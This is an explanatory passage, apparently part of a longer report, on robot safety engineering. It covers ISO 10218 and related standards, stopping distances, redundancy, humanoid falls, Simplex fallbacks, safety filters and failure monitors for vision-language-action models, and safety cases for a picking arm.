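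Because the permitted force varies across the body, an engineer must decide which part the robot might hit. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers typically run a robot at one constant speed, chosen for the possible collision with the strictest limit at that workplace. The robot then moves slowly even when nobody is there. Combining both methods avoids this. The arm in the example could move at 1 m/s while everyone is at least 1.09 m away and slow to 0.34 m/s when someone comes closer.

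The risk of injury from contact with a robot depends on its tool as well as its arm. A force of 50 N spread over a soft, palm-sized pad pushes a person, but the same force behind a blade causes a deep cut. For this reason, ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, with its tool, workpiece and task, can qualify as collaborative.

### Scanner fields on mobile robots

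A mobile robot's safety zone moves with it. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps the area ahead, and the safety controller stops the robot if anything enters the protective field. Many robots also have a larger warning field and slow down when something enters it.

The protective field must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.3 m before braking and about 1.13 m while braking. With a margin of 0.2 m, the field must extend about 1.63 m ahead. At 0.5 m/s, 0.43 m is enough, so the robot can approach a dock without stopping for it. The safety controller should choose the field from the measured wheel speed. If the planner chose it, a planning error could combine a high speed with a short field.

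The long field stops the robot before it hits someone standing still, but may not do so for someone walking towards the robot. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.7 m in the 1.7 seconds the robot takes to react and stop. Unlike someone approaching a fixed arm, this person can usually see the robot coming, and the robot is slowing down.

The calculation also assumes a dry floor. If oil or water halves the braking force, the braking distance doubles to 2.25 m and the robot runs past the end of its field. The scanner scans only a flat plane, so it also misses overhanging objects, such as the cart's shelf in aisle 4. ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include most warehouse transport robots.

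### Performance levels and redundancy

Safety functions can fail too. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for safety-related control systems, grades them by how often they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves them unable to act when needed.

| Performance level | Average operating time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
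| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | More than 10 million hours |

A million hours is more than a century for one robot, but 40 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year accumulate 240,000 hours annually. If their scanners' stop function only just reaches level d, one of the 40 will fail dangerously about every four years. The failure can hurt someone only if the robot has to stop for a person before anyone discovers the fault, so regular testing reduces the risk.

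Designers usually reach level d through redundancy. An emergency stop button, for instance, can have two contacts, each controlling its own switch in the motors' power supply. Either switch can cut the power alone, and the safety controller compares the two. If one switch opens and the other sticks, the robot still stops, and the controller prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault. Without this comparison, the first fault could stay hidden for years until the other switch failed as well.

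Two channels are safer than one only to the extent that they fail independently. If each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking during a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both stick is 1 in a million. But if 2 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both switches, such as overheating in a shared cabinet, those failures alone raise the chance to 1 in 50,000, 20 times as high. Designers therefore try to separate the channels physically or build them from different parts. Running the same program on two computers gives no protection against a fault in that program.

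A performance level doesn't show whether the limit is right. Someone might calculate the separation distance for a robot moving at 1 m/s and later raise its speed to 2 m/s. The scanner could still detect people at 1.09 m with level d reliability, but the robot would stop too late each time.

### What the 2025 revision changed

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for robot manufacturers and one for integrators, the firms that install robots in a workplace. The new edition came out in February 2025, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), and was the first major revision since 2011. *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, reports that the part for manufacturers now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from just a few.

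Much of the change affects how to specify a function rather than what it does. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the two editions in detail:

| Subject | 2011 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance level | d for all robots | d for most robots (Class II); b for small, slow, weak ones (Class I) |
| Separation formula | In a separate technical specification from 2016 | In a binding annex |
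| Limits on contact force and pressure | In the same specification | In an advisory annex covering 29 body regions |
| Restart interlock, monitored standstill and limits on stopping time and distance | Not set out in the same detail | Defined as separate safety functions |
| Safety settings | No specific rules | Checks such as checksums to verify the settings |
| Cybersecurity | Not covered | Threat assessment required, with protection where a threat could affect safety |

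A Class I robot may have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. Its safety functions are allowed to fail dangerously up to ten times as often as a Class II robot's, which makes them cheaper. The looser limit seems reasonable for the arm alone, but the integrator still has to consider what the arm holds.

A checksum is a number calculated from all the safety settings, so changing a setting almost always changes the number. It would help reveal unreported changes, such as a technician narrowing a scanner's field, but only if someone at the next inspection compares the current checksum with the one in the risk assessment.

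The cybersecurity rules matter more now that AI agents can log in to factory software. An agent with a supervisor's password could raise a speed limit as easily as reopen an aisle. A site can prevent this by keeping safety settings behind a separate login that no agent has, or by requiring a person at the robot to confirm any change to them.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements and paperwork to raise engineering costs, even for simple applications, and think they might discourage firms from letting people and robots share a space. They also think leading manufacturers adopted many of the requirements while the standard was still a draft. ISO's list of main changes has no item on learned controllers. This gap is smaller than it appears for most safety functions, because a limit on speed or force applies to any controller.

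### Hazards outside the limits

Safety functions are the best protection against a robot hitting or crushing someone. For example, a safety controller could have detected the excessive force and speed of the simulated π0.5 arm with the frozen camera image and stopped the arm. Someone still has to set the limits correctly, and a learned controller can make that harder by changing what the robot is carrying.

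If a picking arm grips a 0.9 m pipe by one end, the far end may come 0.9 m closer to a person than the gripper does. A safety controller that measures the 1.09 m separation only from the gripper would then leave 0.19 m between the pipe and the person. A heavy item can also lengthen the braking distance. The integrator has to calculate the separation for the largest and heaviest object the robot could pick up, or physically keep larger objects out of its reach.

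Many harmful actions don't break any limit on speed, force or distance. An arm can put the wrong medicine in a parcel with a gentle movement. OpenVLA switched on a simulated stove and left it on, which a speed limit would not have prevented. A gripper might puncture a can of bear repellent with less force than a person can safely withstand. Safety controllers on warehouse robots will not detect that an AI agent has ordered $40,000 worth of pallet wrap, and they will not stop the robots from carrying it.

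Engineers can add protection against some of these hazards if they can identify them in advance and measure them simply. A gas detector can shut down a picking station after a leak, and a barcode reader can reject an aerosol before it reaches the gripper. A simple sensor for "wrong item" or "bad order" is much harder to build, because those errors depend on what somebody wanted. Task software or people must check for them instead.

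A safety function also offers no protection once someone has bypassed it. Workers allege that this was routine at the Stellantis plant where Ronald Adams Sr. died. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes guidance on preventing bypassing at manual loading stations. In a survey of German integrators cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75 per cent said safety standards limited what collaborative robots could achieve. Unnecessary stops tempt people to bypass a safeguard, so a well-calculated 1.4 m zone that stays on protects people better than a 1.7 m zone that somebody disables on busy days.

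### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safer. An arm bolted to the floor stays where it is once its brakes close, and a four-wheeled robot stands still. A two-legged humanoid constantly adjusts its joints to stay upright, so it falls over when its motors lose power.

If an emergency stop makes a legged robot fall, the fall can be more dangerous than the movement the stop was meant to prevent. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, whatever its weight. A robot that went limp would fold at the knees and hips and probably land more slowly, but its path would be difficult to predict. Someone who pressed the emergency stop because the robot had trapped a colleague's arm could bring the robot down on the colleague.

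A falling humanoid also needs much more room. It can land up to 1.7 m away in any direction. If it is walking at 1 m/s and takes one second to fall, and the reaction time is the same as before, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s walks 1.76 m between detection and the end of the fall. With the remaining terms unchanged, the separation distance is 1.76 + 0.1 + 1.7 + 0.2 = 3.76 m. Few employers will want to keep that much floor clear around a humanoid, since its main attraction is that it fits into spaces built for people.

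One alternative is to leave the power on while the robot kneels or sits down, and cut it afterwards. The balance controller then becomes part of the safety function, since people depend on it during the stop. It would need evidence that it is about as reliable as the rest of the function, which is difficult to provide if the controller is a neural network, as in Figure's humanoids. A controlled stop also can't be the only defence, because the battery may fail or the balance controller may be the part that has gone wrong.

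An overhead frame can hold a humanoid up during tests, as one did when a Unitree H1 began to flail in a Chinese factory, but a robot that has to stay attached to a frame loses the benefit of walking. Training a robot to fall softly, as Disney Research did, protects the robot but may not protect a person underneath. In a warehouse with flat floors, mounting two arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base would avoid most of the risk of falling. Legs are easier to justify where the robot has to climb stairs or step over things.

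Existing standards give little guidance on humanoids. Most assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable without active control, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. According to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, companies that deploy humanoids currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls.

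A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, although a fall by a remotely steered humanoid would be just as dangerous.

ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its members on a committee draft, an early version that can still change considerably. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, describes a three-year timeline starting in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The standard will apply to the robot itself.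 ISO plans a second part for integrators, who will have to decide how much space to leave around a robot that might fall.

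## Can a learned controller be kept within bounds while it runs?

Software around a learned controller can keep it within limits that engineers can write as a formula and sensors can measure, such as a minimum distance from a shelf. The software is much less reliable at detecting when the robot is about to fail at its task. Engineers can have a simpler program take over when the robot nears a limit, use a safety filter to correct individual commands, or add a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when the controller's behaviour looks wrong.

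### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex arrangement, a complicated controller that nobody can fully check normally runs the system, with a simple one that engineers have checked as a backup. A switching rule determines which of them is in control. Lui Sha, one of its developers, explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

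Suppose a learned controller steers a warehouse robot at its top speed of 1.5 m/s, and the trusted controller can only brake in a straight line at 1 m/s². The robot then needs 1.125 m to stop. Ten times a second, the switching rule checks whether the trusted controller could still stop in time if the learned one drove for another tenth of a second. The robot covers 0.15 m in that time, so the learned controller can stay in control only if there is at least 1.275 m of clear floor ahead. If there is 1.3 m, it keeps driving. At the next check only 1.15 m is left, so the trusted controller takes over and stops the robot 2.5 cm short of the obstacle.

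The switching rule allows for the furthest the robot could travel before the next check, so engineers don't have to predict what the learned controller will do. They need to verify the braking program, the switching rule and the distance sensor, but not the learned controller's weights. An ordinary protective stop works on the same principle, with a trusted controller that only cuts the power.

Simplex is more useful where cutting the power would be dangerous or wasteful. The trusted controller could keep a humanoid balanced while it kneels, or drive a mobile robot along a fixed line to the nearest waiting place. But a trusted controller that can do more is harder to check. If the learned controller regained control as soon as 1.275 m of floor was clear, the two controllers might alternate several times a second, so the rule for switching back could require 2 m.

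The handover to the trusted controller has to happen while that controller can still recover. A rule based on dry braking distances will switch too late on an oily floor, but a rule that always allows for oil will stop the robot in many places where the learned controller would have got through safely.

### Correcting individual commands

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge but checks each proposed motion and alters it if it would break a stated limit. Many researchers build filters with a control barrier function, h(x), which is a number calculated from the robot's current state, x. The number is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter permits a command only if

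dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. Under this test, h can fall quickly when it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. If a command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the closest command that passes. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the method as fast to compute and minimally invasive, and cites several uses on robot arms.

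For a robot driving straight towards a shelf at speed v, h is the distance to the shelf and shrinks by v every second, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 2 per second and the shelf is 0.5 m away, the robot may drive at up to 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 1.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s, but leaves a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged, along with any command to drive away. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, reaching 0.5 m/s at 0.25 m, so in theory the robot never touches the shelf.

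This works only if the measured distance is right. If the shelf is really 0.3 m away, the limit should have been 0.6 m/s. If the sensor keeps overstating the distance by 0.2 m, the robot may still be moving at 0.4 m/s when it hits the shelf. An engineer who knows the sensor's largest error can subtract it from h, but the robot will then keep further away from everything.

The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. To follow the limit down from 1.0 m/s in this example, it has to brake at 2 m/s². If it can manage only 1 m/s², it needs the whole 0.5 m to stop, and with a delay of 0.1 s it would hit the shelf at about 0.45 m/s. If it is moving at 1.5 m/s when the shelf is 0.5 m away, no filter can prevent the collision.

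A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier. Engineers can also include the braking distance in the function, for example as h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance, v is the speed and a is the braking rate. Then h becomes negative when the robot can no longer stop in time, which is almost the same test as the switching rule in the Simplex example.

### Filters on VLA models

With a VLA model, the filter first has to work out what the robot should avoid. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter called AEGIS to π0.5. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the single object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. Other software locates the object with depth cameras and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. Correcting a command takes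 about a third of a millisecond, less than 2 per cent of each control step.

Hu's team placed obstacles in 16 simulated tasks, either near the target object or in the arm's path, and ran 1,600 episodes. In some tests the gripper could move but not turn, and in others it could do both.

| Share of episodes | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Without a collision, gripper not turning | 18.7% | 77.9% |
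| Without a collision, full motion | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed, full motion | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Task completed, full motion, long tasks only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

The filter prevented most collisions and often helped the arm finish, because without it the arm could knock over objects that then blocked the target. In the long tasks, though, the arm finished less often with the filter. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the model may not recover from them.

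Nearly a third of the full-motion episodes still included a collision, despite a mathematical guarantee against collisions. The guarantee holds only if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid completely encloses it. It also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit something. Hu's team mainly blames perception errors for the remaining collisions. They also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, a common research robot, and published a video but no counts.

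*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for AEGIS on ten other simulated tasks. AEGIS reduced a score for unwanted contact from 47.76 to 29.01, but π0.5's success rate fell from 66.0 to 49.1 per cent. Cui's team was promoting a rival method, but it used matched starting positions and published the figures for each task.

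With the AEGIS filter, success fell most in a task where the arm had to take an onion from among some bottles without disturbing them, from 81.3 to 1.3 per cent. In one run, the filter kept moving the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore from the onion, until time ran out. π0.5 had hardly disturbed the bottles without the filter, so AEGIS prevented almost no contact in this task. In another task, unwanted contact increased with the filter.

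The same thing could happen in a warehouse whenever a robot has to reach between fragile goods. If h treats every nearby bottle as an obstacle, the robot can't pick up the item in the middle. If the engineers shrink the safety margin until it can, a small sensor error is enough to break a bottle. The filter still needs a specification of which objects the robot may touch, and how hard, for each task.

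### Training for safety

A filter doesn't change the model, so the model can keep proposing the same unsuitable movement and the filter can keep rejecting it. Cui and colleagues instead ran the filter without letting it alter any commands and recorded the corrections it would have made. They then retrained π0.5 on the useful corrections and on successful movements that had needed none. After practice on one task, the model succeeded in 74.5 per cent of runs across all ten tasks, with a contact score of 30.76. It made nearly as little contact as with AEGIS and succeeded far more often. But it never completed the hardest task and made a lot of contact while attempting it, so a site would need a separate limit on its movements.

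Other developers include safety in reinforcement learning from the start. SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the model a reward for completing a task and a separate cost for unsafe events such as collisions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training maximises the reward while keeping the cost within a set limit. A common method is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. If the average cost exceeds the limit, the training program raises the weight, which discourages unsafe behaviour. In simulated household tasks, Zhang's team reported a safety cost about 84 per cent lower than that of the best earlier method, with a slightly higher success rate.

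A budget of this kind limits the average across runs but doesn't limit any individual run. If the budget is one collision per 20 tasks, a model that hits something in every twentieth task meets it exactly. The average from training also may not hold in a building that looks different from the simulation; for example, a model that has learned to avoid glass vases may still hit glass bottles.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such training for leaving some violations in place or making robots too cautious. Its method estimates the set of states from which the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards the robot for doing the task inside that set and for getting back to safety near the edge. Across five benchmarks, the reported safety cost was 57 per cent lower on average, and the success rate was 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's. However, the boundary is a learned estimate, based on a vision-language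 model's judgement of what looks unsafe. If the estimate is wrong in an unfamiliar situation, the robot may continue with its task when it should retreat.

Reinforcement learning also needs unsafe attempts to learn from, so most of this work happens in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) proposes using a model that predicts video of what would follow each action, so the robot can learn from predicted collisions. This avoids real breakages if the predictions are accurate. If the video shows a bottle staying upright when a real one would fall, the robot will learn to treat the action that knocks it over as safe.

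### Alarms for likely failure

A filter needs a formula for the danger, and nobody has a good one for a robot being about to drop a carton. Developers of runtime monitors therefore look for signs of failure in the controller itself. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small neural network that takes numbers from inside a VLA model, just before the model turns them into a movement, and calculates a failure score. The network learned to do this from runs labelled as successes or failures.

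The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developers use successful runs that the monitor was not trained on. If they set it so that 5 per cent of those runs would have triggered an alarm, about 5 per cent of future successful runs should trigger one too. This method, a form of conformal prediction, works only if the future runs resemble the earlier ones. On new tasks, *SAFE* had more false alarms than intended in three of five benchmarks.

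One useful way to compare monitors is to pick a failed run and a successful run at random and check how often the monitor gives the failed one the higher score. Guessing would do so half the time. In simulation, *SAFE* did so 78 per cent of the time on new tasks. On a real Franka arm, with 780 runs of 13 tasks, neither it nor any rival method exceeded 64 per cent on new tasks. Its developers suspect that failures on the real robot were too varied to have a common pattern.

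One reason for errors may be that *SAFE* learns from the whole of a failed run as a failure, though failed runs usually begin well. An arm may grasp a carton perfectly and drop it ten seconds later. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their monitor to focus on the most suspicious moment in each run and to score that moment higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

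Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a monitor without failed runs. It applies a simple formula to numbers inside π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the estimate is still 80 per cent at that point, the robot is well behind and the monitor raises an alarm. This should catch an arm that keeps missing its grasp, but it may not catch one that carries out the wrong task at the normal pace, as OpenVLA often did in the Oldenburg tests.

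*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also uses a check for stalled progress, and adds one for inconsistent behaviour. A model that plans several actions at a time replans before it has carried them all out, so each plan overlaps with the next. If the two plans differ sharply where they overlap, the model is probably behaving erratically. When Bhardwaj's team ran this second check on a real arm, it did no better than guessing.

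| Work | Real robot | Runs or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Franka arm | Two tasks, each at two levels | Video only, no counts |
| *SAFE* | Franka arm | 780 runs of 13 tasks | Ranked failed runs above successful ones at most 64% of the time on new tasks |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Franka arm | 120 runs of six tasks | Ranked failed moments above successful ones 81% of the time on new tasks, against 60% for *SAFE* |
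| Park and colleagues | xArm 6 | Two groups of tasks | 91% and 97% balanced accuracy on new tasks, against 80% and 88% for *SAFE* |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so the last two rows do not measure the same thing. The samples are also small. Bhardwaj's team had only 20 runs for each task. Their monitor scored 26 per cent on pouring coffee beans after training that included the task, and 84 per cent after training without it. Training on a task is unlikely to make the monitor that much worse at it, so the gap probably reflects how much the figures for single tasks can vary.

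### Too many false alarms

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the robot seldom fails. Suppose a picking robot carries out 10,000 tasks and fails at 100 of them. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the 9,900 successful tasks will produce 90 real alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real.

The same monitor would look far better on a worse robot:

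| Share of tasks the robot fails | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 37% | 3,330 | 315 | 91% |

The robot in Park's tests failed at about 37 per cent of its tasks, and Bhardwaj's real-robot test had equal numbers of failures and successes. Researchers need many failures to measure a monitor, but a warehouse would not buy a robot that failed that often. As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false. For half the alarms to be real at a 1 per cent failure rate, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 0.9 per cent of successful tasks.

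The assumption of 90 per cent detection is also generous. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, their monitor and two versions of *SAFE* had caught 8 to 37 per cent of failures halfway through the task and 64 to 77 per cent by the end. On average, the alarm came 53 to 75 per cent of the way through. If the arm knocks over a bottle in the first few seconds, an alarm at that point is too late to prevent it.

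A supervisor who spends two minutes on each of the 585 alarms will spend 19.5 hours in total, more than 16 of those hours on robots that were working properly. The supervisor will soon start to dismiss alarms without looking, just as people come to bypass a scanner that keeps triggering stops for loose plastic wrap.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

*SAFE* mentions three responses: stopping, backtracking and asking for help. The right choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm and on what the robot is doing. An arm with an empty gripper can usually stop without harm, but stopping an arm halfway through pouring a liquid may cause the spill that the monitor predicted. A mobile robot that stops in a fire exit or a busy crossing creates a new hazard.

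The first response to an alarm should therefore be quick enough that false alarms hardly matter. The arm could slow down, take a new camera image and check the weight in its gripper. If this takes ten seconds, 585 alarms take up about an hour and a half of robot time and no human time. A simple weight sensor can settle many cases, since a gripper that should be holding a 2 kg carton but registers no weight has dropped it or never picked it up.

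If the check confirms a problem, the robot can put the item down or go back the way it came. An ordinary program should control this movement, because the alarm suggests that the learned controller is in a situation it handles badly. The program can follow the recorded path in reverse or move to a fixed position. A person may have stepped into the space behind the arm, so the safety controller has to keep working throughout.

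The robot needs to call someone only after that, and the call should include the camera image, the instruction and the reason for the alarm. The robot should also have a retry limit. An arm that misses a carton, backs away and tries again will often succeed, but one that has crushed the carton's corner may crush it further each time. After two attempts, the robot could put the carton aside for a person and move on to the next one.

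None of these responses protects a person from a sudden blow, because most alarms come too late and some failures trigger no alarm. The safety controller therefore has to act without waiting for the monitor. Such a monitor is also a poor way to decide when Simplex should switch controllers. The switch has to happen before the robot leaves the region where the trusted controller can recover, and a monitor that misses a quarter of failures can't ensure that.

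### Learned control in running plants

The best-known examples of learned controllers kept within bounds in daily industrial use come from cooling systems and chemical plants. In 2016 DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to use them. By 2018 Google had let the system change the settings itself. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the action that would save the most energy within safety limits.

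The plant's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. The AI discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. Engineers also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some possible savings. If something went wrong or an operator wanted to take over, the existing rule-based controls resumed. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when the system started.

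This closely resembles Simplex, which suits cooling well because a large hall warms up slowly and the old controls have minutes to take over. A robot hand, by comparison, can move half a metre in a second. Temperature and pressure are also easy to measure, and the plant has run on the old controls for years. A picking robot with a VLA model may have no older program that can do its job, so its fallback can make it safe but can't keep the parcels moving.

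Later savings at other buildings were smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane, reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two sites. These figures suggest that a buyer shouldn't expect 30 per cent everywhere, but they don't show that the method had become worse, because the baselines differ.

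Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, used reinforcement learning in a chemical plant owned by JSR. For 35 days in early 2022, the learned controller operated valves at a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep liquid levels steady and product quality within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not managed all three at once, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator of the plant before connecting it.

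ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR's business, formally adopted the controller in 2023 after about a year of operation. The companies reported 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its learned controllers were working together at a Saudi Aramco gas plant to remove acid gases from natural gas.

The companies selling or using these systems supplied all the figures, and they have published little about how often the fallbacks took over. A safety engineer would find that number more useful than the energy savings. If the old controls resumed once a year, the learned controller was probably working well inside its limits, but if they resumed every day, safety depended heavily on those limits and an error in one of them would be serious.

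The fallback can also deteriorate. Operators who no longer adjust the valves by hand will get slower at it, and those who join later may never have done it on a difficult day. A plant can guard against this by returning to manual control for a few hours every month, though this sacrifices some steam. A warehouse could run its robots on the trusted controller for part of a quiet shift, which would also show whether an update had broken that controller.

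## How can anyone show in advance that a robot will stay within bounds?

Somebody has to decide whether a robot is safe enough before it starts work. A trial period is rarely enough to show this, because the most serious failures happen too infrequently to turn up in a few weeks of testing. Engineers therefore combine test results with calculations and a written argument about what would happen if the robot's controller went wrong. European law sometimes requires an outside body to check this work, while American law mostly leaves it to the employer.

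### What a clean test record proves

If a robot fails dangerously λ times per hour on average, the chance that it gets through n hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. After n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

By this measure, a short record without failures proves little. Even if Figure's humanoids sorted parcels for 200 hours without a dangerous failure, they could still average one every 67 hours.

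A safety function that barely reaches performance level d fails dangerously about once per million hours. To show by testing alone that a robot does better than that, engineers need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and 1,000 robots would take 125 days. If one dangerous failure occurred, the total would rise to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the 1,000 robots.

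The large fleet is a fair substitute for the single robot only if all the hours are equally informative. A trial from May to early September includes no Christmas rush and no workers in thick winter coats, and its new robots will not be old enough to have worn brakes. An hour also counts as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A robot that can no longer detect people does no harm until someone steps in front of it. If someone does so once every 1,000 hours, 3 million hours contain only 3,000 encounters. Even if the robots stopped every time, their true failure rate could still be one in 1,000 encounters.

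Makers of conventional safety functions calculate the failure rate of a whole function from its parts and their arrangement, instead of running 3-million-hour trials. They can do this because they know from long experience how often switches, relays and sensors fail. Nobody can do the same for a neural network, because its weights don't wear out at a known rate and whether it fails depends on the images it receives.

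### Updates and new sites

The 3/n rule applies to one version of the software in one mix of conditions. Suppose 1,000 robots run continuously and their manufacturer retrains the learned controller every month. Each version accumulates about 730,000 hours, so even if it has no failures, the rule shows only that it fails less than once per 243,000 hours, which is in the range of performance level b. If no evidence carried over between versions, ten years of operation would not support a stronger claim.

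Some safety evidence usually still applies after an update. If the update changes only the colour of a status light, an engineer can compare the old and new code and show that the braking program is the same. Retraining a neural network, however, can change every weight, so extra training on cartons may alter how the robot handles bottles. Engineers can repeat their planned tests on the new version within days, but the long record of daily operation comes from the old one.

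A new site changes the conditions a robot works in. Suppose a camera-guided robot fails only when low sun shines into its lens, and the test sites had such sunlight in 1 per cent of hours. A warehouse with a glass wall facing west might have it in 10 per cent of hours, and the robot would then fail ten times as often.

### Simulation and lists of scenarios

Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare situation as often as they like. If a person crosses the robot's path in low sun once every 100 hours, and the robot fails to stop in two of 10,000 simulated crossings, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 2/10,000, or two per million hours. That is twice the limit for level d. Testing 10,000 crossings on a real floor would take a million hours and might injure two people.

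The estimate depends on the accuracy of both inputs. If people cross in low sun once every ten hours, the true rate is ten times the estimate. Simulated glare must also affect the camera as real glare does. In the camera-fault tests on π0.5, for example, the real arm did not always behave like the simulated one. Engineers can check for such differences by running a few hundred of the same scenarios on a real robot.

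Engineers also have to choose which scenarios to run. If six conditions, such as lighting, floor surface and load, each have five settings, there are 15,625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 tests can include every pair of settings, such as low sun with a wet floor, but it will miss many failures that need three conditions at once. Coverage of 100 per cent means only that the engineers tested everything on their list. In aisle 4, for example, nobody had listed the carts that workers park there after lunch.

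### A safety case for a picking arm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Here is a fragment for a robot arm that has a learned controller and picks goods from a bin next to a packing table. It uses the 1.09 m separation distance calculated earlier for a robot moving at 1 m/s.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm stops before anyone can touch it or the item it is holding. |
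| Argument | Whatever the learned controller commands, the safety controller limits the arm to 1 m/s and cuts the power when someone comes within 1.39 m of the gripper. The arm needs 1.09 m, and items stick out by at most 0.3 m. |
| Evidence | The distance calculation; stopping times measured with the heaviest permitted item; documents showing that the scanner's stop function reaches level d; tests in which engineers send the arm the fastest and most abrupt commands it accepts. |
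| Assumption most likely to fail | No item in the bin sticks out more than 0.3 m from the gripper. |

The argument allows for the worst movement the learned controller could command, so the evidence doesn't include the controller's success rate, and nobody has to show that it behaves well for 3 million hours.

The assumption about item length is the weakest part because people outside the safety team can break it without knowing. For example, a buyer might add a 0.9 m curtain rail to the catalogue. An arm with a fixed program might have no grasp for it and reject it, but a learned controller will probably try to pick it up. If it grips the rail by one end, the arm needs a separation distance of 1.99 m, but the safety controller still won't act until someone is 1.39 m away. The safety case should name the person who must review it before anyone adds longer goods.

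A claim that the arm won't puncture pressurised cans would need other evidence, since the safety controller doesn't protect the cans. Even if the arm handled 3,000 cans without a puncture, its puncture rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a site that handles 500 cans a day would have a leak every other day on average. It is easier to show that the cans are kept away from the arm than to show that the arm won't puncture them.

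People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and this can make them careless about evidence against it. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the work on its safety case. A site can reduce this risk by paying someone with no stake in the project to look for flaws in the safety case.

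### Looking for dangerous commands

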